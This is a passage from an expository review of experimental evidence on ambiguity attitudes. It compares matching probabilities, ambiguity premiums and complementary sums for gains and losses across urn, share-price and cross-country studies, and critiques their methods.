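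The fourfold pattern is also the usual summary of the older experiments, which Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) review in *Ambiguity attitudes*. Some of those experiments produced matching probabilities of around 0.3 for events with an even chance and 0.2 for events with a 10 percent chance. If people saw the even-chance event and its complement as equally likely, the two matching probabilities would sum to about 0.6, far below 1. The corresponding sum for the 10 percent event can't be calculated without a matching probability for the 90 percent event. Trautmann and van de Kuilen found mixed results on what moderates these attitudes and on whether they predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

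### Seven groups with one bet each

The experiments behind the pattern differed in prizes, payment and types of urn, which could explain some of the contrast between gains and losses. To remove these differences, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, gave 501 people versions of a single design. Each person chose a colour before hearing anything about the task. The ambiguous bet depended on whether a chip of that colour was drawn from a bag of 100 chips, which held at most two colours in some groups and at most ten in others. Everyone first chose between this bet and a risky bet with a 50 or 10 percent chance, then filled in a list of nine such choices. Losses came out of a €20 endowment.

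These are the results for the four groups that could only win or only lose €20:

| Bet | Took the ambiguous bet | Median matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| Win, 50% | 38.9% | 0.48 |
| Lose, 50% | 47.9% | 0.53 |
| Win, 10% | 57.7% | 0.12 |
| Lose, 10% | 63.0% | 0.09 |

The typical person was indistinguishable from someone neutral to ambiguity. With two colours and no reason to favour either, doubling the medians gives sums of about 0.95 for gains and 1.05 for losses, the symmetric pattern that a single mild aversion to ambiguity would produce. But the list moved in steps of 5 points, so someone exactly indifferent at 50 percent would also end up at either 0.475 or 0.525, which are the two medians before rounding. By this criterion, between 63 and 78 percent of people in each of the four groups were near neutral.

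Kocher and colleagues then looked only at the others and found the fourfold pattern. The median was 0.43 for both even-chance bets and 0.15 for both 10 percent bets. Doubling 0.43 gives a sum of about 0.86 for both gains and losses, so these people were averse to ambiguity when they could win and sought it when they could lose. The two sums do not mirror each other, which favours separate weights for losses.

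However, the list ran from 25 to 65 percent for the even-chance bets and from 1 to 25 percent for the unlikely ones, so people who switched at a random row would average about 45 and 13 percent and seem to show the fourfold pattern without having any attitude to ambiguity. The direct choices, which came before the list, are better evidence. Among the people who were not near neutral, 15 percent took the ambiguous bet for even-chance gains and 65 percent for even-chance losses, compared with 71 percent for unlikely gains and 28 percent for unlikely losses. So the list cannot have created the whole pattern, but each of these subgroups had only 17 to 26 people.

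None of the four groups bet on a 90 percent event, but two further groups made equivalent bets, in which everyone either won €10 or lost €10. One group won if their own colour came up out of ten and lost otherwise. These outcomes were reversed for the other group. Since the two possible payoffs were the same in both groups, the first group was betting on an unlikely event and the second on its complement.

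In the first group, the median person matched the ambiguous bet with a known 0.115 chance of winning. In the second, the median match was a known 0.115 chance of losing, which leaves a 0.885 chance of winning. The two chances of winning sum to 1.00. The lopsided list does not distort this sum much, because it pushes the first chance up and the second down.

The direct choices gave a different result. The risky bet attracted 32.9 percent of the first group and 42.0 percent of the second, which together fall 25 points short of 100 percent (95 percent interval about 9 to 41 points). If errors were symmetric, more people would have chosen the ambiguous bet on both sides than the risky bet on both sides, which suggests that the subjective probabilities sum to more than one. But 81 percent of the first group and 67 percent of the second were near neutral on the list, and a slight tendency to break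 ties towards the ambiguous bag would be enough to produce the gap. Neither measure shows a sum below one for an unlikely event and its complement.

### Both sides in thirty countries

*Off the Charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018) has the largest data set that includes likely and unlikely bets for both gains and losses, with 2,939 students. One urn held eight balls numbered 1 to 8. The other also held eight balls with numbers from 1 to 8, but some numbers could be missing and others repeated. Students priced bets on both urns by choosing between each bet and a series of sure amounts. Some bets gave a chance of winning the equivalent of €20 and others a chance of losing it, with probabilities from 1/8 to 7/8 in the known urn.

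The ambiguity premium is the price of the risky bet minus the price of the matching ambiguous one, divided by the prize. If the two premiums for a pair of chances that add up to one are themselves added, the result is the amount by which the ambiguous total falls short of the known one. For losses the sign turns round, and a premium paid to avoid ambiguity raises the ambiguous total. The regressions that l'Haridon and colleagues fitted imply these averages:

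| Chance | Gains: ambiguous price lower by | Losses: ambiguous price higher by |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 7/8 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.17 | 0.07 |

For gains, the total for ambiguous chances was below the total for known chances by about 17 percent of the prize, and most of that gap came from the likely side. A study of only the 1/8 bet would have found almost no aversion. For losses, the ambiguous total was above the known one, as aversion on both sides implies, but the excess was less than half the shortfall for gains. If losses mirrored gains and utility equalled money, the two gaps would be the same size.

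These gaps are differences between two urns, not distances from 1, because people may also misweight the known chances. They also rest on the assumption that a euro is worth the same whichever urn it comes from. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) tested that assumption in *Source-Dependence of Utility and Loss Aversion*, using 75 students and imaginary bets for large sums, such as a gain of €2,000. They found no significant difference between known and unknown chances, either in utility or in how much more a loss counted than an equal gain. The study may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

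Suspicion is a more serious rival explanation. The experimenters chose the numbers, and a student who expected few winning numbers and many losing ones would produce a shortfall for gains and an excess for losses. L'Haridon's team ran a pilot in which students picked their own numbers and found no difference. Anyone who attributes the effect to simple suspicion would also have to explain why it was so much weaker for losses.

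For gains, students in every country were averse to ambiguity. The premium in Belgium averaged about 0.10, which makes the ambiguous total 0.20 lower than the known one. For losses, students in Cambodia were extremely averse to ambiguity, those in Peru, Tunisia and the United Kingdom were close to neutral, and those in Nigeria sought it. Excluding Cambodia, countries with more aversion for gains tended to have more aversion for losses (correlation 0.44), so the sums for gains and losses tended to move in opposite directions.

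Nationality predicts very little about a given student's premiums. Hardly any of the variation in premiums for gains lay between countries, about 16 percent lay between students, and 84 percent lay between answers by the same student. Sex, age, grades, field of study and other characteristics together explained at most 3 percent of the variation between students. The chance of winning or losing explained 19 percent of the variation between a student's answers for gains and about 10 percent for losses, even when the model let its effect differ between students. The same kind of model explained around three quarters of that variation for risky prices. Some of this gap is expected, because a sensible price has to rise with the chance of winning, while a premium is the difference between two prices and contains the errors of both. A country's average sum can therefore be informative even when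 a single student's sum is mostly noise.

### A week and a month of share prices

People outside laboratories can often learn about an ambiguous event before they bet on it. Baillon and colleagues studied this learning from the start by using shares that had just joined the New York Stock Exchange. Their 64 finance students owned options that paid €20 depending on whether a share rose by more than 0.5 percent, fell by more than 0.5 percent, or stayed in between on its 21st trading day. The students did not know which companies the shares belonged to. They saw no price history for one share, the first five daily returns for another, and the first 20 for a third. They then chose whether to sell each option at a range of prices.

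The median selling prices give a sum for "down" and its exact complement, "in between or up". They also show by how much the separate weights of "up" and "in between" exceed the weight of the two combined, which is subadditivity in the mathematicians' sense:

| History | "Down" | "In between or up" | Complementary sum | Parts minus whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €7.50 | €12.50 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
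| One week | €9.00 | €12.50 | 1.08 | 0.20 |
| One month | €7.50 | €13.50 | 1.05 | 0.08 |

Dividing prices by €20 is reasonable here because the median student's utility was linear. A month of data more than halved the amount by which the parts exceeded the whole, while the complementary sum stayed near one or slightly above. In a statistical model that allowed for errors, the sums were about 1.08, 1.14 and 1.10. Information made the students more sensitive to likelihood but no less averse to ambiguity, though on average they had shown no aversion at the start.

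That average may be too high, because people often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. If ownership raised every price by 10 percent, a true sum of 0.95 would look like 1.05. This would affect all three rows alike, so the lack of a trend is more certain than the level. Finance students may also feel competent to bet on shares, which could raise their sums. Each student's sum was fairly stable across the three conditions, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.79 for the index of pessimism that determines the sum. The correlations for insensitivity ranged from 0.28 to 0.69.

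### What the options traders showed

Options traders with years of experience still departed from expected utility when Fox and colleagues had them price bets on future share values. The phrase "subadditive decision weights" in the article's title refers to Tversky's bounded subadditivity, not to complementary weights that sum to less than one. An increase in likelihood changed the traders' prices more when it made an impossible event possible, or a possible event certain, than when it only made a possible event more likely.

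Take three equally likely ranges for a share price, and a bet that covers one, then two, then all three. These two traders both fit the description:

| | Weight added by the first range | By the second | By the third | Sum for one range and its complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Trader 2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Only the second has a complementary sum below one, because its last step is larger than its first. The general finding that both end steps are large does not distinguish the two. The traders' results are evidence that insensitivity persists despite expertise, as it did among the students after a month of data, but not that the complementary sum is below one.

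### More draws from the same urn

Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity*, controlled the amount of information more tightly and measured bets on both colors for every person. Their 98 students faced 11 covered urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. For ten of the urns, students saw a sample of up to 12 balls drawn with replacement. They then compared a bet on red with bets on urns of known composition, which varied in steps of 10 balls, and did the same for black. Before making any choices, each student drew envelopes containing the question that would count, which reduces the incentive to hedge.

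The degree of ambiguity is the variance of the chance of red, given the sample. If a student starts by treating every proportion as equally likely and then sees y red balls in n draws, the variance is

(y + 1)(n − y + 1) / [(n + 2)²(n + 3)].

A sample of one red ball and one black gives 0.05, and a sample of five of each gives 0.019. Both samples have the same proportion of red balls, but the larger one leaves less doubt about the urn's contents.

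The average complementary sum was 0.84 for the urn without a sample and 0.91 for the urns with one. Among the sampled urns, the sum rose as the variance fell. Klingebiel and Zhu's fitted line implies a sum of about 0.84 after one ball of each colour and 0.92 after five of each. The line can't extend far beyond the sampled urns, because at the unsampled urn's variance of 0.10 it implies a sum of 0.72 instead of the observed 0.84.

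For 40 students, individual lines crossed from sums above one at low ambiguity to sums below one at high ambiguity. Klingebiel and Zhu interpret the crossing point as a personal threshold of confidence. But each line is estimated from ten noisy sums, so even if every student had the same true line, starting just below one and sloping down, errors would make many of the estimated lines cross one. They also report that a student's answers for nine urns predicted the answer for the tenth much better than the answer for the unsampled urn did. Nine answers together contain less error than one, so part of that advantage would remain even if the degree of ambiguity did not matter. A fairer test would compare the line's predictions with each student's plain average over the nine urns.

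These urns may not have been ambiguous. The experimenters rolled a die to choose among 11 possible mixes, from no red balls to 100, and told the students so. Every mix was equally likely, so the chance of drawing red from the unsampled urn was one half, as in one of Halevy's two-stage urns. When there was a sample, a student who knew Bayes' rule could use it to work out the chance. The shortfall of 0.16 may therefore reflect trouble with two-stage chances more than a dislike of unknown ones.

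### Agreements and conflicts

For gains, prices in 30 countries, choices between bags and bets on stock indices all show that people give up more to avoid ambiguity when the event is likely than when it is unlikely. The results differ when the values for an event and its complement are added. Among the students in 30 countries, the sum fell clearly short of the sum for known chances even for the pair 1/8 and 7/8, whereas in the two German groups who could win or lose €10, the sum was about one for 10 and 90 percent. The difference may come from the possibility of losing, or from using prices in one experiment and matching probabilities in the other. Eliciting matching probabilities from the same people for a gain with a 10 percent likelihood and for its 90 percent complement would help separate these explanations.

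The evidence on losses conflicts more sharply. The sum for losses is above the sum for known chances in the 30-country averages, close to one in Kocher and colleagues' full groups, and well below one among the minority of their participants with clear attitudes. In all three, ambiguity aversion at even chances is weaker for losses than for gains, which is hard to reconcile with theories in which the sums for gains and losses must mirror each other.

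Extra information raised the sum of subjective probabilities when it came from more urn draws, but hardly did when it came from more share prices. Henkel's students also had much the same sums for weather four days away as for weather eight weeks away. In the share-price and weather experiments, however, the students' average sums were already one or more, so there was no average shortfall for information to reduce. An experiment on learning would be more informative with people who start out ambiguity averse, and with an urn whose contents were not chosen by a known roll of a die.
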